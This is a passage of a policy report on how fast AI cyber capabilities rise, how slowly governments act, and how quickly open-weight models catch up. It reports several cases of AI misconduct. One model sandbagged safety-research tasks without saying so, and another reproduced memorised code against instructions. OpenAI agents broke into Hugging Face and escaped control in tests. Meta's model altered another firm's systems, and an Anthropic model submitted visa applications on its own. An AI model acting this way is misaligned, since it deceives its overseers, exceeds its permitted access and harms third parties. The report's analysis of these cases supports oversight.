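Scores can also be too high. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which gave correct answers without showing the skill the test was meant to measure. Evaluators need to check how a model reached its answer before they treat the score as the minimum it can do.

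A test score understates what a model can do if the model holds back. A model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly on it, and UK AISI found that models could sometimes do this when prompted. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, compared with 16% in matched tasks described as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse.

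### How ability jumps between tests

A developer or government that tests models at intervals assumes that ability will not rise too far between tests. Results from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated computer networks in 2026 show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

One of the networks, called "The Last Ones", represents a company with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no defenders watching for intruders. On average, Opus 4.6, released in February, got only partway through the attack, as GLM-5.2 later did. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model had yet completed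 "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system, according to Digital Today. UK AISI called April's improvements some of the largest it had seen since it began testing.

By December the institute had a much harder network, which it had secured against attack and given no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, already available in August, never broke into it. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In these tests, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were again no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so real networks may be harder to attack. But there was no sign in Sol's failures that OpenAI's next leading model would succeed every time.

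The institute published this result 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's public release. OpenAI had already designated the model Critical on other evidence and could still have withdrawn it. If a developer had published the weights of such a model in September, copies would already have been in circulation when the result came out in December, and the developer could not have withdrawn them.

Arithmetic partly explains such jumps. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability q, independently of the others, and one failure ends the attack, it completes the whole attack with probability q³².

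| Success at each step | Success over all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A modest improvement in the success rate of each step, from 90% to 98%, turns an attack that almost always fails into one that works half the time. Real attacks don't follow this calculation exactly, because a model can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. The example still shows why evaluators should record how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported no completed multi-stage attacks, but noted that the model often managed the early stages before failing. GLM-5.3 completed three such attacks only a few months later, so the partial successes were a better warning than the score of zero.

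A reassuring result can also go out of date quickly. In July, the US and UK institutes found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. The evidence was sound for Kimi K3, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 within a month, and by October that model was producing working attacks on Firefox.

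### Whether forecasts can shorten the delay

The time it takes to evaluate a model would matter less if developers could accurately predict its dangerous capabilities before training it. To make such a forecast, a developer can train several small models, measure how their abilities rise with computing power, and extend the curve to the larger model.

The record of predicting dangerous capabilities is discouraging. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer because it could not make such predictions with confidence. A curve based on model size would also have missed the rise in cyber ability in GLM-5.3, which is the same size as GLM-5.2. Z.ai could track how that ability rose with further training, but was still surprised by the speed.

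Trends across successive models have correctly indicated that capabilities would improve, but they have been a poor guide to when. On 6 March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate had doubled in six months on one cyber benchmark and in four months on another. They had just seen Opus 4.6 write an attack on a Firefox flaw, though the attack worked only in a test environment, and they expected models to get better at this. The following month, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks by itself.

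UK AISI's data show roughly what a numerical forecast would have predicted. By mid-2025, leading models had a 50% chance of completing cyber tasks that would take an expert a little over an hour, and the length of such tasks was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, models would have reached 20 hours, the estimated length of the network "The Last Ones", after 4.3 doublings, or 35 months, in the spring of 2028. Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026, about two years earlier. Even a doubling time of four months would have given a forecast of November 2026, seven months too late.

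This comparison somewhat overstates how wrong the trend was. UK AISI said that its report was not a forecast and that the true doubling time might be shorter than eight months. One simulated network may also be easier than its length suggests, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in only two of ten attempts, which is below a 50% success rate. Even so, a government that had used the trend to schedule its preparations would have been badly unprepared.

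Forecasts of when other developers will match an existing model look more reliable. In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, which implied an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. GLM-5.3 came out in August and scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. UK AISI had warned that its estimate might not hold for the spring's large jumps, so one success is weak evidence. But forecasting is easier when somebody has already shown that a capability is possible.

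Forecasts can still help evaluators decide when to start testing, because starting too early does far less harm than wrongly delaying a release. Evaluators could also test a model repeatedly during training, as Højmark and Newman recommend for detecting models that reason about their own training. Repeated tests of cyber ability would have let an outside evaluator see GLM-5.3's unexpected improvement as it happened, weeks before the announcement. This requires the developer to give evaluators access before the model is ready for release. Without that access, evaluators start late, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

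## How long governments take to act on AI evidence

The US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published its weights, but neither had the power to stop the publication. Decision latency, the time from knowing of a danger to making a binding decision, depends on who has such power and how willing they are to use it. In 2026, the US government acted within days in one case but had still made no binding decision after four months in another.

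### From Mythos Preview to a federal review

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* observed that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely. The White House took about four months to settle on a way to review such models in advance.

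On 5 May, Politico reported that the administration was circulating a draft executive order. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that companies should release models only after they had been "proven safe", like a new drug. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, backed away from the idea that evening (Bailey 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*). Later in May the administration pulled a version of the order after technology executives had gathered at the White House to see it signed, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues 2026).

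President Trump signed the order on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that it was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. One of the few changes cut the time the government can have with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). CAISI needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, so 30 days would probably allow a similar assessment and 14 would not. Neither period would be long enough to settle a question like the one about biological weapons that Anthropic could not answer in nine months.

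The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model whose only danger is its knowledge of biology might therefore escape review. The section on the framework states that it does not authorise mandatory licences for developing or publishing models.

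Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

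The day counts in this table are approximate because they run from early April.

| Date in 2026 | Move | Days | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | 0 | Voluntary |
| 5–6 May | White House floats approval before release, then retreats | 30 | Proposal only |
| Same week | CAISI signs agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft | 30 | Voluntary |
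| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | 60 | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 70 | Binding |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | 80 | Voluntary |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its restrictions | 85 | Binding |
| 8 July | Administration reportedly approves the wider launch of GPT-5.6 | 95 | Voluntary |
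| 4 August | Officials show companies the finished review framework | 120 | Voluntary |

#### What the review leaves out

The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Fortune (2026) reported that a mixed group of officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge. The White House kept the text private, and on 9 September a group of advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

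The review therefore covers models that a developer can withdraw but exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Officials told companies in August that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign against a ban on Chinese open models, led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy also thinks a ban would be a terrible idea, but a safety review is different from a ban.

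Meta's case shows how odd the exemption can be. During a security test, a testing contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, 27 days after releasing the model to the public. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and doing so would be enough to exempt that model from the review.

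Defenders of the exemption often argue that reviewing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by distilling them or training them further. But the developer of a closed model can at least watch for such attempts and close accounts. It would make more sense to review open-weight models with the safeguards already removed. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) want CAISI to develop evaluations that assume the safeguards will fail, though they recognise that passing might then be prohibitively hard for very capable models.

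### From the Hugging Face break-in to a lawsuit

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI took about ten days to tell Hugging Face that the system was OpenAI's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly announced that its agents were responsible (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Times in the table start from that day because every government could then know which company to question.

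| Date | Move | Days | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | 0 | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 70 | Voluntary |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | 71 | Litigation |
| By 13 October | Federal task force tells companies to report and fix rogue behaviour | 84 | Voluntary, with a warning |
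| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 | Litigation |
| 3 December | White House publishes dates for the accord's commitments | 135 | Voluntary |
| 31 December | Deadline for safety teams, outside auditors and plans for technical controls | 163 | Voluntary |
| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum internal standards; target for a board review | 194 | Voluntary |

The one-page accord asks companies for four layers of checks, including some by independent directors and outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It contained no dates, and the companies and the White House took another 65 days to agree on some. There is still no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

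The task force, which the president announced on 4 October (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*), was quicker to make demands. After an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately. It did so within nine days of its creation, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports. But when it adopted its charter on 15 October, it discussed no new laws or rules. It gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends on 12 February 2027, nearly seven months after OpenAI's announcement.

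California's lawsuit is the only step in this sequence that could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. The state wants a court to order the company to stop the alleged unlawful practices, pay $2,500 for each violation and give up any profits from them. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control during tests on more than 80 occasions, although the company had made only 27 of these public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, the investigation has already been useful, because it produced evidence that voluntary disclosure had not. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

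By early December, more than 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, none of these moves had produced a binding decision about its testing. Meanwhile, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, and OpenAI had released Astra. OpenAI itself acted much faster, restricting internal work with Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical.

### The slower route of legislation

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Developers' duties under those rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

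The Commission can now require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine developers that refuse, though a recall would do little about published weights. Just Security also criticises the Act, which followed five years of deliberation, for not specifying how far companies must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction.

American states have acted faster by passing laws that require less of developers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a demanding bill, in 2024. The state then passed SB 53, which requires developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risks but does not let a regulator halt a release. New York's RAISE Act does not let a regulator do so either.

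| Law | From proposal to effect | Deadline for reporting an incident | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | 5 years 3 months, to enforcement | Under the Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Nearly 2 years, counting from SB 1047; in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
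| New York, RAISE Act | About 22 months; takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | No |

The reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the days that pass before anyone notices that agents have escaped. They also apply only to what the law counts as an incident. SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. A broader definition would get evidence to the state sooner, but officials would still need the power to act on it.

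Congress has passed no comparable law. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought in July that a major AI bill was unlikely in 2026 and advised the administration to build its capacity without waiting for one.

### What sets the pace

Whether a government takes days or months to act depends in large part on whether it already has the legal authority. The Commerce Department could restrict Fable 5 three days after its public release because export-control law already let it write to a single company without consulting anyone. California likewise sued under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, neither of which was written with AI in mind. The Fable 5 restriction suggests that Just Security was too pessimistic in April about whether any government could stop a release. Officials may already have had the power to do so, though it is contested and nobody had tried to use it in this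 way.

Governments can act quickly under existing laws because they don't have to pass new ones, but those laws fit AI poorly. An export law led Anthropic to cut off American users, and a nuisance suit came four months after the attack it concerned. Neither provides a standard that developers could use in advance to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Officials also need staff who can interpret the evidence, and the US government had made this harder. In January 2025, the administration rescinded a plan for Commerce to collect developers' safety-test results, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In March 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. A month later, Anthropic had the model that officials most needed to understand. Bailey argues that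 a government that cannot see capabilities as they emerge can only react to them, and wants CAISI to have more staff, technical expertise and authority.

More staff would not have settled the disagreements inside the White House, where Hassett and Wiles contradicted each other within a day. The disagreements were partly about values, such as how much delay an American company should accept while Chinese competitors continue, and partly about facts. Evidence did change minds about the facts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a critic of AI "doomers", conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side", but only once the model could already attack real software. Sceptics may take much longer to persuade about biological weapons, because nobody can run the decisive experiment.

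### What the government has to prove

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. An approval process like the one for drugs, which Hassett used as a comparison, would have put that burden on developers, so uncertainty would have delayed a release. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, puts the burden on the government. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

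Anthropic had reason to want a court involved, because in June it lost its two best models as a result of a letter that gave no details of the danger. A judge could also act quickly, since American courts can grant temporary orders within days. But the judge might require too much evidence. If a court had to find a model more likely than not to be dangerous, it would act only when the risk was above 50%. In the earlier worked example, holding back a release for one period was worthwhile at any risk above about 7%, or above about 0.7% if the damage was ten times as large. The court's threshold would be about seven times too high in the first case and more than seventy times too high in the second.

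Under this standard, a government lawyer with the evidence that Anthropic had gathered on biological weapons after nine months would probably lose. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra might also have failed the test when the company imposed them, because it had concluded only that it could not rule out the danger.

The word "imminent" is a separate problem for model weights, because publication may be days away while the catastrophe is months away, after someone has trained the model further. A court asked about GLM-5.2 in June could reasonably have found no imminent catastrophe, yet within two months Z.ai had turned it into the much more dangerous GLM-5.3. For weights, a better question would be whether the last chance to prevent serious harm is about to pass.

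A lower standard of proof is easier to defend if the restriction is short. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Under such a law, officials could delay a release first and defend the decision afterwards. The public would face less risk while the court deliberated, but the developer would face more delay. Restricting first suits the publication of model weights, which cannot be undone, provided that the restriction expires unless the government meets a higher standard of proof.

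### Whether fast action was good action

Critics from across the political spectrum accept that the administration moved fast in June but object to how it decided. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe "an arbitrary process with unknown standards, obscure rules, and contested legal authority", in which good relations with the government may count as much as safety. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime" and complains that officials devise its standards in secret. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. The June export order did not formally breach the executive order's licensing clause, which limits only the section on voluntary review, but a company that saw what happened to Anthropic had good reason to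 treat the next request as mandatory.

The improvised approach arguably worked, since defenders got time to repair software, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, and the restrictions ended within weeks. But this depended a great deal on the kind of model involved. Mythos was on Anthropic's servers, so the government could cut off access and later restore it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also think defenders may have needed only a few weeks' lead. They expect biological threats to be harder to handle because vaccines and stockpiles take so long to prepare, and open-weight releases because nobody can take them back.

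Speed matters even more when a company has not yet published its weights than it did in June. That is a reason to accept a rougher decision, as long as the hold is short.

Arbitrary decisions can also delay the evidence that governments need. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that executives who discover a dangerous capability may hesitate to tell an unpredictable government. Suppose improvising lets officials decide in 3 days instead of 30. If developers respond by reporting their findings 28 days later, the government acts a day later than it would have with the slower procedure.

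The June order also depended on someone bringing officials the evidence. Amazon's chief executive had taken the company's concerns to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Just Security. Officials could ask OpenAI for a limited release of GPT-5.6 because the company showed them the model before launching it. The review does not include American companies about to publish model weights, so they have no established occasion to show the weights to anyone. Commerce might be able to stop the release with a letter, but only if officials hear about the danger before the files are online.

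## How long before others have the same capability

The Commerce Department can order an American company not to publish a model's weights, but it cannot stop a developer in Beijing from training a model with the same ability. The time gained by the order depends on the diffusion lag, which is how long open-weight models take to catch up. For cyberattacks, most estimates of this lag made in 2026 are between four and seven months.

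### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the same test score. Suppose the best closed model scored 50 in January, 60 in April and 70 in July, and an open-weight model scores 60 in September. It matches the closed model from April, so the lag is five months.

The lag also depends on how researchers treat near misses. If the open-weight model scored 59, it would match only the January model under a strict rule, and the lag would be eight months. Researchers using a lenient rule would count 59 and 60 as a tie, because few tests are precise enough to separate them, and the lag would stay at five months.

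Epoch AI applies a lenient rule to its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied far more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

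In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 4 months behind closed models. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be 6 months. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the scores suggest a lag of about 7 months.

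These figures measure how long open-weight models took to catch up, but only on abilities they have already matched. An ability that is unusually hard to copy is left out until someone copies it, so the average may underestimate how long others would take to match a sudden new jump.

### Estimates for cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute published its first estimate in July 2026, using two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 tasks that each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro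 matched a closed model that was five months older.

The institute also tested the models on attacks in simulated computer networks, including a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones". Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall in them for different reasons, either because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task. Together, the two tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

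The American agency CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, judging its cyber abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6, which is about four months older, and its overall abilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. An earlier study estimated how long people need for 291 hacking tasks, with help from ten security professionals, then compared models by the length of task they could complete. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed models, according to an issue of the newsletter Import AI reposted on 4o4-ai.

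In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) applied Epoch AI's method to a separate index of cyber ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

| Evaluator | Published | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a strict rule |
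| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all abilities | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

This table gives only limited evidence of trends. UK AISI's figures suggest that open-weight models are catching up in cyber ability. Epoch AI's newer general estimate puts them slightly further behind than its older one, but Epoch AI changed its method between the two, and the newer figure of 4 months lies well within the older one's margin of error. The October cyber figure comes from a different organisation and a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the narrowing in UK AISI's figures has reversed.

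### Why the estimates differ

UK AISI estimated a lag of four months for a model on one kind of test and nearly seven months for the same model on another. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every model with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its period. An old test eventually becomes too easy to separate the leading models. On a set of school mathematics problems in CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, which taken alone would suggest no lag at all.

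Models can score higher on public tests because developers trained for them or because similar problems turned up in the training data. Independent researchers who compared 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily see. The gap on both kinds of test was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

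Bad hosting may explain part of that difference. People who run private tests often reach open models through outside hosting companies, to keep their questions from the developer, and some of those companies run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and still found a large difference. On a public collection of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap may be wider on the private test simply because that test is harder.

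Estimates of the lag are too short because they leave out models that developers have not yet released. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, OpenAI was already testing Astra, which the public could not use until September. Z.ai was therefore further behind the best existing model than a comparison with released models shows. A developer's staff, and any government it tells, know of an ability somewhat earlier than these estimates imply.

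Weak testing makes open models look further behind than they are, and UK AISI suspects its own results have this problem. Anyone with the weights can spend months trying to get the best performance from the model.

For a regulator worried about misuse, how evaluators treat safeguards matters at least as much. To measure the American models' full capabilities, CAISI switched off their outer safeguards, such as the filters that check requests. Ordinary customers cannot do this. A criminal choosing between GLM-5.2 and a filtered American model may well have got more help from GLM-5.2, even though it was measured as four months behind. The lag measures how long an ability takes to reach an open-weight model, which is also when many would-be attackers can first use it freely.

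### What lets other developers catch up

#### Published methods and experience

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek matched it on several benchmarks 4.3 months later, in January 2025, with R1, and published the model's weights and an account of its training. Secrecy gained OpenAI a few months, but little about how to train such a model remained secret after R1's release.

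A government can ask developers not to publish methods that would help others build dangerous abilities, but it cannot withdraw a paper that people have already read or make engineers forget what they know. *GLM-5.3*, an August article in the newsletter Interconnects, says the simplest explanation for the success of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model is that Z.ai is very good at what it does. The team behind it released its first GLM model in 2021.

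#### Falling costs

Later developers need much less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek trained V3, released 21 months later, with about a sixth as many. V3 scores 133 on the general index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

Export controls on advanced chips make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies. This can slow a developer that needs a very large training run, but each year a follower needs a smaller run to reach the same capability. Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of computing have the same weakness. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 on the index in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of the 10^26 threshold in the US export rule of January 2025.

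GLM-5.3 was cheaper still to reach from where Z.ai stood, because the company only had to train GLM-5.2 further.

#### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation can save a developer much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3 and of having access to Nvidia chips covered by export controls. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

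The dates limit how much of Kimi K3 could have come from Fable. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been open to the public for a total of only about 18 days because of the June export order. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but is unlikely to have used them earlier.

The Decoder interprets Kimi K3's uneven results as a sign of distillation. The model did well on general benchmarks but scored 32% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76%. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced attacks. This explanation is plausible, but a developer that put little effort into cyber training would get the same pattern.

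If the explanation is right, filters on a hosted model protect against direct misuse and also keep the most dangerous skills out of other developers' training data. Developers can also find and close accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of requests. A government could help by requiring companies to verify large customers and to share what they learn about distillation attempts. But these measures gain limited time, because models can also learn these skills through practice tasks. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced a month after Kimi K3, became good at writing attacks this way.

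#### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities at once, without spending what the developer spent to create them. Theft is the cause of diffusion that policy can control most, because the developer alone holds the weights and a government can require it to guard them. Assuming that open-weight developers did their own training, better security would not lengthen the measured lag, but it would prevent the lag from suddenly shrinking to the few hours or days it takes to copy the files.

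Policy can do the most about theft, something about distillation and access to chips, and very little about published methods or the falling cost of training. Nobody has measured how many months sooner each of these lets others catch up, so a government cannot say how much time it would gain by stopping distillation altogether.

### When an open-weight match for Mythos Preview was due

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Adding each estimate of the lag to that date gives a forecast of when an open-weight model would first match it.

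| Lag | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 4 months, general index | 7 August 2026 |
| 4–7 months, UK AISI's cyber tests | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| 5.7 months, timed hacking tasks | Late September 2026 |
| 6–10 months, UK AISI's tests of 2025 models | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |
| 8–10 months, private benchmarks | 7 December 2026 to 7 February 2027 |

The table leaves out Epoch AI's cyber estimate of 6 to 7 months because the estimate is based on GLM-5.3 and so cannot count as a forecast of that model.

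Whether another model has matched Mythos Preview depends on the standard used. An easy standard is completing "The Last Ones" at least once, which Mythos Preview was the first model to do. Kimi K3 did so in July, in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. On average, however, Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, two of which completed the attack in six and seven out of ten attempts.

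GLM-5.3 is a much better candidate. It came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of attack-writing and on ExploitBench, although Z.ai measured one of the ExploitBench scores and CAISI the other. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic gains from presenting a rival's open model as dangerous, but Lambert, who defends open models and thinks people exaggerated the danger, agrees that GLM-5.3 has crossed the Mythos threshold (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

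Epoch AI's cyber index leaves some doubt about whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. The estimate of 6 to 7 months was published on 16 October, and counting back from that date gives the weeks around the Mythos announcement, which would confirm the match. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights instead gives late January or February, when the best closed models were still a step below Mythos Preview. The index is also a stricter test than any one skill because it covers many cyber skills, and a model can equal Mythos at writing attacks while falling short at others.

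An open-weight model with the same ability to write attacks first became available on 28 August, when Z.ai published its weights. That was 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Anthropic's announcement, including the two weeks for which Z.ai held the weights back. The date falls near the early end of UK AISI's range. The forecast based on the private benchmarks was at least three months too late, perhaps because attack-writing is easier to train than the abilities those benchmarks measure. A program can check whether an attack worked, so a developer can let a model practise on thousands of examples without paying people to mark them.

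One correct forecast does not establish that the next gap will last four or five months. UK AISI also warned against applying its figures to anything but cyber ability, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly the ability to help with biological weapons would spread.

#### What happened after the match

Some people predicted severe consequences before Mythos Preview had an open-weight equal. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. By early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Lambert saw little public evidence of change and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the Mythos weights in April.

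Later that month, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to talk about "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the earlier view, but admitted feeling nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

Neither month settles the argument. Before the quiet September, trusted defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, a head start they would not have had if the weights had been public in April. The wave of disclosures does not measure how many attacks succeeded. A disclosure often means that someone is repairing the flaw, and defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws.

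#### From data centres to home computers

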